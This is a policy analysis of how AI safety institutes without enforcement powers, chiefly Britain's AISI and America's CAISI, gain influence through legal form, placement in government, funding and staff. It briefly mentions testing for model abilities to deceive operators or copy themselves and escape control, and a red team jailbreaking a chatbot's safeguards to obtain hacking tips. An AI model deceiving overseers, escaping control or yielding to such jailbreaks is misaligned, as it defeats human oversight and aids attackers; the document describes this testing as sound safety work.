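# How AI safety institutes without enforcement powers gain influence over developers and governments

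## What the institutes are and what they have in place of legal force

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without the power to make or enforce rules. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and six more countries had followed by late 2025. Institute staff examine the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and report their findings to the developer and to their own government. The developer can decline to hand over the model or ignore the findings.

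Most public bodies responsible for safety have enforcement power, which is the legal authority to compel information, block an action or impose a penalty. An aviation regulator, for example, can ground an aircraft. An institute without this power has to get what it needs from companies and ministers in some other way.

### What an institute does

The companies that matter most to an institute are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Frontier" has no agreed definition. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), uses the word loosely to mean the cutting edge of AI.

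An institute's main work is evaluation, which means structured tests of what a model can do or how well its protections hold. The founders of the British institute planned four kinds. Testers would check whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack or trying to acquire a weapon. They would look for harm to society, such as biased outputs or mass persuasion. They would probe the model's safeguards, the protections a developer adds to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. And they would look for abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

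Testers evaluate safeguards mostly by attacking them. They write requests designed to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer, known as jailbreaks, and see how much effort it takes. How well the safeguards hold is a separate question from what the model can do, because a model may have dangerous knowledge but reliably refuse to share it. A government would want to know both.

Pre-deployment access, meaning access to a model before its release to customers or the public, matters because the developer can still fix flaws or hold the model back before outsiders can exploit them. The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, tests models before and after launch. It gets early access under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a report from October 2026.

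The UK government said in a 2023 paper that its institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Part of the reason was that a test can miss an ability that a model has. The government also argued that the state should evaluate models because some national security tests need secret knowledge that private testers cannot have.

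### How the British and American bodies changed their names and purposes

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. Formally, the institute began as a taskforce on advanced models that the government announced in April 2023. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, when he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

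The UK government announced AISI's change of name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary who made the change, gives this date in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, and the government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, carries the same date. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, mistakenly gives January 2025.

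The OECD entry also describes the new mandate as broader, which is at most partly correct. Kyle added a team on criminal misuse, but he removed bias and freedom of speech from the agenda, and security had been within AISI's scope from the start. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, where biased outputs and systemic discrimination were among the testing priorities.

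Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, takes a harsher view in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, arguing that the British and American institutes now deal only with security risks and that both governments are abandoning the vocabulary of AI safety. This overstates the change in the UK, where AISI dropped some of the social questions but kept most of the rest of its agenda. It still lists research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control them if they don't, and how they might manipulate people. Kyle's letter also kept risks that come from the models themselves rather than from malicious users.

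In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department that had housed AISI. The government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. Dunlop called the breakup a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

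The American centre was renamed again in the autumn of 2026. President Trump signed an order on 29 September (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*) under which federal agencies were to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), very probably because of that order. Below, CAISI refers to the American body and AISI to the British one, under all their names.

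CAISI's purpose has changed more than AISI's. In 2024 its three stated goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice in it and support the institutions working on it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and it also assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

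### The other institutes, and what the first ones had in common

Japan set up an institute in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and Canada, France, South Korea and India have since created their own bodies. What they do varies a good deal. The European Union's AI Office runs similar tests, but it is a regulator that can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the AI Act, according to the OECD's 2024 overview, *AI Safety Institutes*. Many of these bodies belong to an international network that has also dropped "safety" from its title. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

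*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the most careful early description of the model, compares the British, American and Japanese institutes as they stood in autumn 2024. All three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The paper sorts their work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations at the centre of each.

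Some of what the institutes had in common was still only planned. Only the UK had published substantial evaluation results by then. The US institute had about a dozen staff and had mostly issued strategy documents and draft guidelines. Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own.

Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of regulatory power was partly an advantage because it kept the institutes small and quick, spared them the procedures that a body issuing penalties needs, and kept them out of some political fights. This is plausible, but the institutes were about a year old at most, and there was no similar regulator to compare them with. Araujo and colleagues also saw a case for combining technical experts and regulatory powers in one agency, so that the rules benefit from the expertise.

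Two years later, only part of the description still holds. The British and American bodies have both dropped "safety" from their names, and CAISI's mandate now includes trade and competition with rivals. But neither has gained regulatory powers.

### Four resources of government

It helps to ask what a government body can have other than legal force. The political scientist Christopher Hood gave a standard answer in *The Tools of Government* (1983), where he sorted the means at a government's disposal into four:

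- information, which Hood called "nodality" because it comes from sitting at a point in a network where a lot of news passes through;
- legal authority, the official power to demand, forbid, guarantee or adjudicate;
- money, or anything that can be exchanged like money;
- organisation, meaning skilled people and the buildings and equipment they work with.

Hood added that governments use each of these in two ways, to find out what is going on and to change it.

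An institute most plainly lacks legal authority, which in Hood's scheme includes issuing certificates as well as forbidding things. A body that certified models as safe could put pressure on developers by withholding the certificate, even if it could not block a release. AISI's founders also gave up that option.

AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year, which pays for staff and for grants to outside researchers. That is enough to steer a small research field, but not enough to pay a frontier developer to change its plans. AISI also has no power to fine developers.

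AISI is much stronger on organisation, and few other institutes have comparable resources. It has more than 100 technical staff, many from industry and universities, and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers.

An institute can also have information that no single developer has. If it has access agreements with several companies, it sees unreleased models that they hide from each other, and it can combine what it learns with intelligence from its own government and its allies. But the developers supply much of this information and can stop sharing it. The UK government acknowledged at the outset that its institute's research and evaluations would depend on access to the companies' systems.

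In terms of Hood's two uses, an institute is fairly well equipped to find things out but badly equipped to change them. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand information and punish developers that break the rules.

### Why developers and governments might listen anyway

One reason companies cooperate with a body that can't compel them is that the state may pass a law if they don't. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy", a phrase associated with Fritz Scharpf. Suppose cooperation costs a company *c*, a law would cost it *L*, and cooperating lowers the probability of that law by *d*. On this motive alone, the company cooperates when *c* < *d* × *L*.

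The company's incentive to cooperate depends on *d*, the difference that cooperation makes to the likelihood of a law, and not on how likely the law is overall. Cooperation gains the company nothing if the government will never legislate, or if it will legislate whatever companies do. The formula also implies, awkwardly, that a company acting on this motive cooperates because it expects to make regulation less likely.

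In 2024, Araujo and colleagues judged that belonging to government had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused could face stronger enforcement later. They had no case of a company changing its mind for this reason, and recent British experience doesn't fit the idea very well. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". If Polo was right, the threat of British legislation was weak. Yet AISI was testing the latest models that same month. Developers may have been thinking of laws elsewhere or had quite different motives.

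Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed the more general idea of resource dependence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Whoever controls something you need has power over you, and has more if you need it badly and can't get it elsewhere. An institute needs frontier models, and only a handful of companies have them, so developers hold most of the power in the relationship. Institutes have some power too, because a company that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a chemical weapon may need government experts with secret knowledge to find out.

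Another government can have power over both an institute and the developers whose models it tests. The Indian Express noted reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Narayan was confident that AISI could test the latest models, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

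The last idea is the boundary organisation, the political scientist David Guston's term for a body that works between two groups with different aims and answers to both. Guston had science and politics in mind, but an AI safety institute works mainly between developers and government. AISI's founders described almost exactly this role when they proposed that it could act as a "trusted intermediary". Developers had no clear channel for telling the government about their systems, and competition law and commercial secrecy limited what they could tell each other. Rachovitsa similarly describes a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy.

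AISI's leadership reflects its role as a boundary organisation between developers and government. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, has led the governance team at OpenAI and advised the prime minister on AI, and one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind. People with such careers can explain each side to the other, but they also give outsiders grounds to worry about capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. A boundary organisation has to keep both sides' trust at once, yet what reassures a developer, such as discretion about test results, may make a legislator suspicious.

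### What counts as influence

None of this amounts to influence yet. Influence here means a change in what a developer or a government does that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose AISI's testers find a jailbreak and the developer fixes it before release. The fix counts as influence if the developer's own team had missed the flaw, or had found it and decided to ship anyway. If the team had found it a week earlier and was already going to fix it, AISI changed nothing, even though a press release would look the same.

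The same goes for governments. A minister may cite an institute's report to support a decision made months earlier, while a warning in a private meeting may stop a bad policy and leave no public trace. AI Security Institute staff describe their close work with AI companies as a way to "support their safety-related decisions". They may well be right, but supporting a decision the company had already made would not count as influence. Often only the developer knows what it would have done without the institute, and it has its own reasons to overstate or understate the institute's role.

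## Choosing a legal basis and a place in government

How a government creates an institute largely determines who can later abolish it or change its purpose. The government has five main options: a minister's decision, an executive order, a unit inside an existing agency, a partnership with an outside research organisation, and a statute. These can overlap. CAISI, for example, is a unit inside an existing agency, and the Commerce Department set it up within days of a presidential order on AI.

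Neither AISI nor CAISI has a statutory footing, meaning that no act of the legislature sets its existence and duties.

### Five legal forms

| Legal form | Time to set up | Who can abolish or redirect it | What it can promise a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's decision | Weeks or months | The minister, a successor or the prime minister | Secrecy under a contract, but nothing about future laws |
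| Executive order | Days to sign, months to carry out | The president or a successor | Only what existing law lets agencies offer |
| Unit inside an existing agency | Weeks or months | The head of the agency or its parent department | Whatever the agency's own statutes allow |
| Outside research organisation | Months, if a suitable centre exists | The government, by ending the funding, or the organisation, by pulling out | Secrecy under a contract with a partner that cannot speak for ministers |
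| Statute | Usually years | The legislature, though ministers can still neglect it | Legal protection that binds later ministers until repeal |

The British and American founders were in a hurry. The UK government had an institute about seven months after announcing a taskforce. Legislation is much slower. In 2024 the US House science committee approved a bill to create an American centre by statute, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, but two years later Congress still had not passed such a bill.

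A president can issue or revoke an executive order quickly. President Biden's order of October 2023 told NIST to write guidelines on AI and make testing environments available. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. The American institute continued after the order ended, probably because it was already a working part of NIST and nobody in the new administration chose to close it.

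Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. A university centre already has researchers and equipment, and it may have more freedom than a ministry in hiring. But it has less access to ministers and to the secret intelligence that some tests need.

A company that hands over an unreleased model wants its secrets kept, and a contract can largely ensure that. It may also want an assurance that cooperating now will not lead to compulsion later, but no institute, including Britain's AISI, can give one. Narayan, the British AI minister, told Reuters in August 2026 that the government would consider, if necessary, rules forcing companies to test models before deployment, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

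Two months earlier, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two of its models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A developer's voluntary agreement with a testing unit does not prevent the department above that unit from restricting the developer's models.

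### The UK: a directorate that the prime minister could move

Until July 2026 AISI was a directorate within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could change it without asking Parliament. In 2025 Kyle changed its name and agenda with only a press release and a letter. He had said in late 2024 that he would legislate to make AISI a body at arm's length from ministers, but no act followed.

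On his first day as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the department that housed AISI. A British government normally has to put an order before Parliament to move a minister's statutory functions to another department. AISI had no statutory functions, and the government announced its transfer to the Cabinet Office in half a sentence of a fact sheet.

The new host has advantages. The Cabinet Office now contains an AI taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI, and Narayan, who works partly from there, attends cabinet. AISI already had a personal link to the prime minister, because Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and his adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), though she still advises the taskforce. A place in the right department is more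 durable than a personal link, which can end when that person leaves. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham under its own name on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. A directorate deep inside a science department would more often go through its secretary of state.

Moving has drawbacks, however. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The same article cites an estimate from the Institute for Government, a research organisation, that a new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity. The reshuffle also removed the post of technology secretary, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, so AISI no longer has a department whose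 main business is technology. A unit at the centre of government also depends heavily on the prime minister's interest. Burnham wants AI policy close to him, but a successor may not, and could move AISI again just as easily.

### The US: a centre inside a standards agency

CAISI relies mostly on the legal authority of its host, NIST. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks and to support technical standards. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added research and facilities for testing. NIST's summaries of the two acts don't mention a centre for testing frontier models. Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Howard Lutnick could therefore rename it and change its purpose in 2025 on his own authority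 as commerce secretary.

NIST was a sensible place to start. It has written voluntary technical standards with industry for decades and does not regulate AI companies, so developers have less to fear from it than from an agency that could fine them. But a standards agency steers its units towards standards work. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a congressional hearing in 2026 that the centre should focus on what NIST is "really good at", meaning standards. Finding out whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon is closer to intelligence work than to measurement.

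CAISI's current mandate reflects this division. The centre can make "voluntary agreements" with developers, but the evaluations NIST assigns it to lead under them are "unclassified". On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models for voluntary review before release. Although CAISI had been testing frontier models for the government, the order gave the most sensitive part of the new work, designing classified tests, to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

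CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. The story relies on unnamed officials, but the plan resembles what happened in London in July. Both governments had placed their testers in a technical department, then decided they wanted them, or at least their leaders, closer to the top of government.

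A founder choosing a host therefore has to trade access to companies against access to ministers. Companies find a technical agency easier to deal with, while ministers listen more readily to a unit in their own department. An intelligence agency would have classified knowledge and security clearances, but would probably find it harder to publish results or recruit academics. Based on the record, I would favour starting in a technical agency, because an institute needs models to test before it has findings to give ministers.

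### The House draft, clause by clause

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has argued that it is unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" for AI. His proposed remedy is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft dated 16 June that would establish CAISI in law. It would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days. This would be the body's fourth name, and its initials would again be CAISI.

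The draft would require the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements with companies able to develop or evaluate frontier systems. The agreements would cover both classified and unclassified evaluations, including those of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which would fill the gap in the present mandate. The director would have to offer agreements, but companies could refuse them. The centre would also have to evaluate American and adversary systems whether or not their developers had signed an agreement, though without one it could presumably test only systems already on the market.

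Another clause would guarantee the director a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the White House convenes. Most units of this size take part only when invited. If this clause had been law in June, the director would have had a right to join any such process that led to the order on model reviews. The president could still decide not to hold a formal process, or settle the matter with a few people before it began.

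The director could also send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, and to the White House science office. At present a warning from CAISI has to go through NIST and the Commerce Department, and either could soften it or hold it back. The clause would formally remove that obstacle, but the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, and the draft gives the director no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. A director who repeatedly bypassed the secretary might soon lose the job.

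The director could choose to publish any evaluation the centre had carried out, or none of them. The power to publish matters because the prospect of a bad public report is one of the few kinds of pressure an institute can put on a developer. A separate confidentiality clause would keep companies' information secret unless they agreed to its release.

The draft then states that it gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". This clause has a political use, because it lets developers sign an agreement and sceptical Republicans vote for the bill without worrying that a court or a later director will interpret the word "evaluate" as a power to regulate. It may look legally redundant, since American agencies have only the powers that Congress grants them and nothing else in the text grants any of these.

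The section would expire five years after it became law. If Congress passed it in December 2026, it would run until December 2031, past the 2028 presidential election. Expiry would not necessarily close the centre, because the secretary could keep running it as Lutnick does now, but the director would lose the guaranteed seat and the right to advise the council. The draft authorises funding through fiscal year 2032, about nine months past the expiry date, which suggests that the drafters did not check the two clauses against each other very closely.

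Obernolte's committee worked from a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The revision leaves the centre's place in government, freedom to publish and expiry date unchanged, and still denies it enforcement powers. Some of the changes slightly reduce its independence. The June draft would have let the centre decide which systems counted as frontier systems. The revision would require it to coordinate the definition with the White House science office, the intelligence chief and CISA, and the definition would cover any system with implications for national or economic security. The centre's publications would also go through NIST's internal review where the director found that practicable.

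The revision also drops a passage ruling out new regulatory authority for any other federal, state or local public body. The omission creates no new power, but it makes the text slightly less emphatic in ruling out such authority.

### What has happened to the bill

Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with three other Republicans and a Democrat, according to the U.S. House record. A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. Members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking of how far AI can do AI research by itself. Obernolte offered amendments to increase funding and remove a cap on expert staff but withdrew both, and the committee left those questions for later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

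The American Institute of Physics' tracker entry for the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), lists no action after 25 June. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte told an industry conference that month that he might combine them into one bill for a vote in December.

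Combining the centre with the rest of the package in one bill could hurt its chances. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, had started with a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. Nobody on the committee voted against the centre, but the override has drawn more opposition than anything else in the package. A combined bill would delay the centre until Congress resolved the dispute over the override.

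Congress also has little time to pass the summer's AI bill. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses, and Democrats will then control both chambers. House Republicans still hoped in late November to meet that deadline, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The report gives the bill's funding as $100 million a year until 2029, which matches the large draft and not the bill that the committee approved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the related bill on frontier safety and may go ahead without Obernolte.

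The incoming majority could easily revive a proposal that its members supported in committee, but it may also want something stronger. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The reviews would normally take 30 days, and release would generally depend on adopting the NSA's recommendations. If Congress gave the NSA this role, CAISI could end up with a secure legal basis but much less to do.

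### South Korea: a statute with powers held elsewhere

South Korea has already written its institute into law. It opened the institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research organisation. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. As in Obernolte's plan, the legislature gave a legal basis to a body that already existed, so the institute could start work without waiting for a statute.

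Article 12 of the act assigns the institute research on risks, evaluation methods, technical standards and policy, along with international cooperation. It provides for government funding within budget limits but gives the institute no power to inspect or punish companies. It also doesn't guarantee that the institute will exist, because the science minister "may" operate one. The American draft is firmer, since the commerce secretary "shall" establish the centre.

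Yet the Korean institute is in a stronger position with developers than CAISI would be, because the same act gives the minister enforcement powers. Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the ministry, and the institute's legal tasks include supporting this work. The minister can investigate suspected violations, order a company to correct them and fine it if it refuses. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A fine that small would hardly matter to a frontier developer, but a public order might well concern it.

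### What a statute adds without a power to compel

The House draft would have prevented only some of the changes since 2025. Lutnick could not have renamed the centre, because the name would have been in the act. He could have added to its purposes, because the draft lets the director take any action needed to carry out very broad aims, but he could not lawfully have stopped it from evaluating models. The president could still have given classified testing to other agencies, even if CAISI's director had argued against it in the meeting. The White House could still have taken three senior officials, because the draft does not protect the centre's staff.

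A statute like this mostly protects the institute from the rest of the government. Closing the institute would require an act of Congress, and its officials could cite the law when another agency leaves them out. The draft also requires a yearly report on budget and goals to one committee in each chamber, which would give some legislators a regular reason to ask what the centre had been doing. An administration that disliked the centre could still weaken it, because Congress has to approve the money separately and the secretary chooses the director.

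Legislation also commits an institute to whatever purpose is in favour when it passes. The 2024 bill was about evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. In 2026, Obernolte's committee approved a purpose clause without those words, and the centre's listed activities now begin with national and economic security. A founder who cares about the older purposes might reasonably prefer no statute to this one, or at least welcome its expiry.

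Developers would gain a legal guarantee of secrecy and a counterpart likely to last five years, which might make some of them more willing to sign an agreement, but they would be as free as before to refuse. When a company refuses to work with the institute, the minister's powers in South Korea probably matter more than the legal article that names the institute, because the company may still have to answer to the ministry.

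## Securing money and technical staff

An institute that cannot order developers to cooperate has to offer them something useful, and its ability to do so depends mostly on its staff. A developer gains from outside testing when the testers find flaws that its own people missed. The Star reported that in the spring of 2026 AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, took about six hours to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get it to give hacking tips. Companies then try to fix such flaws and report back to the team. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that some developers said they had chosen to work with the British institute because its work was the best.

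To hire such testers, an institute needs good salaries and a fairly secure budget, since few specialists will leave a developer for a post that may vanish within a year. Testers also need computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains in its 2026 costing of CAISI that a model's performance depends partly on the tools and instructions around it, so testers have to try many set-ups to find out what it can do. Testers who can run only a few attempts will tend to underestimate the model.

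### What the institutes have to spend

The main figures in the table are converted at $1.33 to the pound and $0.72 to the Canadian dollar. The budget figure for the AI Security Institute (AISI) comes from its *About* page, and the Canadian and Singaporean figures come from the Centre for Future Generations.

| Institute | Funding | In US dollars | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66 million a year | $88 million a year | Government commitment until 2030 |
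| CAISI (US), 2026 | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million of a loan | $15 million | One year |
| CAISI under the House draft | $20 million a year | $20 million a year | 2027 to 2032, if Congress votes the money each year |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | $7 million a year | 2024 to 2029 |
| Singapore | S$50 million set-up grant in 2022 | $37 million in total | A single grant |

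AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion (about $2 billion), though it shares them with other researchers and cannot spend their value on anything else. The Institute for Progress budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, which comes to less than $6 million a year even for a fully equipped CAISI.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) puts it at about eight times. The estimates differ mainly because only Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's budget.

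The Institute for Progress estimates that one technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people if the centre bought nothing else. The think tank estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards work, and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The larger sum is close to AISI's budget, but this is weak evidence that an institute needs that much, because the think tank used AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks. It also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million if the US spent the same share of its government budget on CAISI as the UK spends on AISI. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs no more in a country with a larger government.

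The $20 million in the U.S. House of Representatives' draft falls short of even the basic version, and of the $27 million the president requested for CAISI in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. In June he withdrew a funding amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that a House rule stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million. Uncertainty about CAISI's needs may also have kept the figure low, but the rule better explains why it is exactly $20 million.

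### How long the money lasts

The Centre for Future Generations reported that by 2024 the British government had promised to keep AISI's yearly funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030. Such a promise lets managers hire for multi-year projects. However, it is only a promise by ministers, and AISI published its £66 million figure while it was part of the science department, which Burnham has since abolished.

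CAISI's funding depends on a yearly vote in Congress and on its parent agency, NIST. For 2026, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million of that on CAISI, so NIST could have given the centre less. Trump signed the spending act on 23 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Signs Law Allocating $51M for NTIA*, 2026), almost four months into the fiscal year. The next budget is late too. On 12 November, six weeks into fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft. These delays make hiring difficult, because it is hard for a manager to offer someone a job in October if Congress may not settle the budget until January.

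Yearly votes in Congress have kept CAISI small but have funded it steadily, at $10 million in each of three fiscal years under two presidents. For 2026, Congress also mostly ignored the administration's requests for deep cuts at the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and at the science agencies, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

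The administration's 2027 budget request favours CAISI over the rest of NIST. It would cut NIST's funding from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects requested by individual members of Congress, according to figures presented to the agency's advisers in June (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). CAISI's extra $16 million is the only programme increase in the request. However, the centre still relies on NIST for buildings, administration and scientific colleagues, all of which the cuts could affect.

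CAISI's loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. NIST received $10 million from July 2024 and has so far committed $6.2 million of it, according to the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. The loan's stated purpose, helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, covers only part of CAISI's work. Such money can pay for software or a contract, but it is poorly suited to funding a permanent post. Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman, told FedScoop in 2024 that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Obernolte had asked for another $10 million in the regular budget, but Congress refused.

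Singapore funded its institute through a university centre for trustworthy digital technology, which received the S$50 million two years before it took on its new role. The centre's existing staff and equipment allow a quick start, but when the set-up grant runs out, the centre has to persuade the government to renew it, possibly in competition with other research. Canada's five-year allocation postpones that problem, although $7 million a year would pay for only about 20 people at American costs.

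For hiring, the British arrangement is clearly the best of these. A smaller sum spread over five years may be worth more to an institute than a larger sum for one year, because specialists take months to recruit and longer to become useful.

### Pay and recruitment

Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government between other jobs. Short stays bring in up-to-date knowledge of how developers work. But the institute has to keep replacing people, and a tester who expects to return to industry may not want to annoy a future employer.

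The NIST budget request includes 34 new posts for CAISI, among them AI research scientists, evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Apart from three administrative posts, they carry average salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. If AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, as Transformer reports, CAISI probably has thirty-odd people, and the new posts would roughly double its staff. NIST expects to fill them gradually and has budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year, whose salaries take up less than a quarter of the extra $16 million. Much of the rest would go on research contracts, other services and equipment.

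The House draft would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules, and pay each of them up to the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. If overheads add 80% to salaries, as the Institute for Progress assumes, 15 experts on the maximum salary would cost about $8 million a year, or two-fifths of the $20 million. The think tank notes that NIST already has ways to pay senior researchers above the usual civil service maximum. The draft would make this simpler for a small group, but most testers would stay on ordinary pay.

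Some recruits care less about money. Davies, a computer scientist on AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the British taskforce that became AISI had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier developers within 81 days. The American institute took 74 days to appoint Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. The EU's AI Office, which had more secure legal backing than either, still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit after 104 days. These counts start from slightly different points, but they suggest that legal powers don't attract specialists by themselves.

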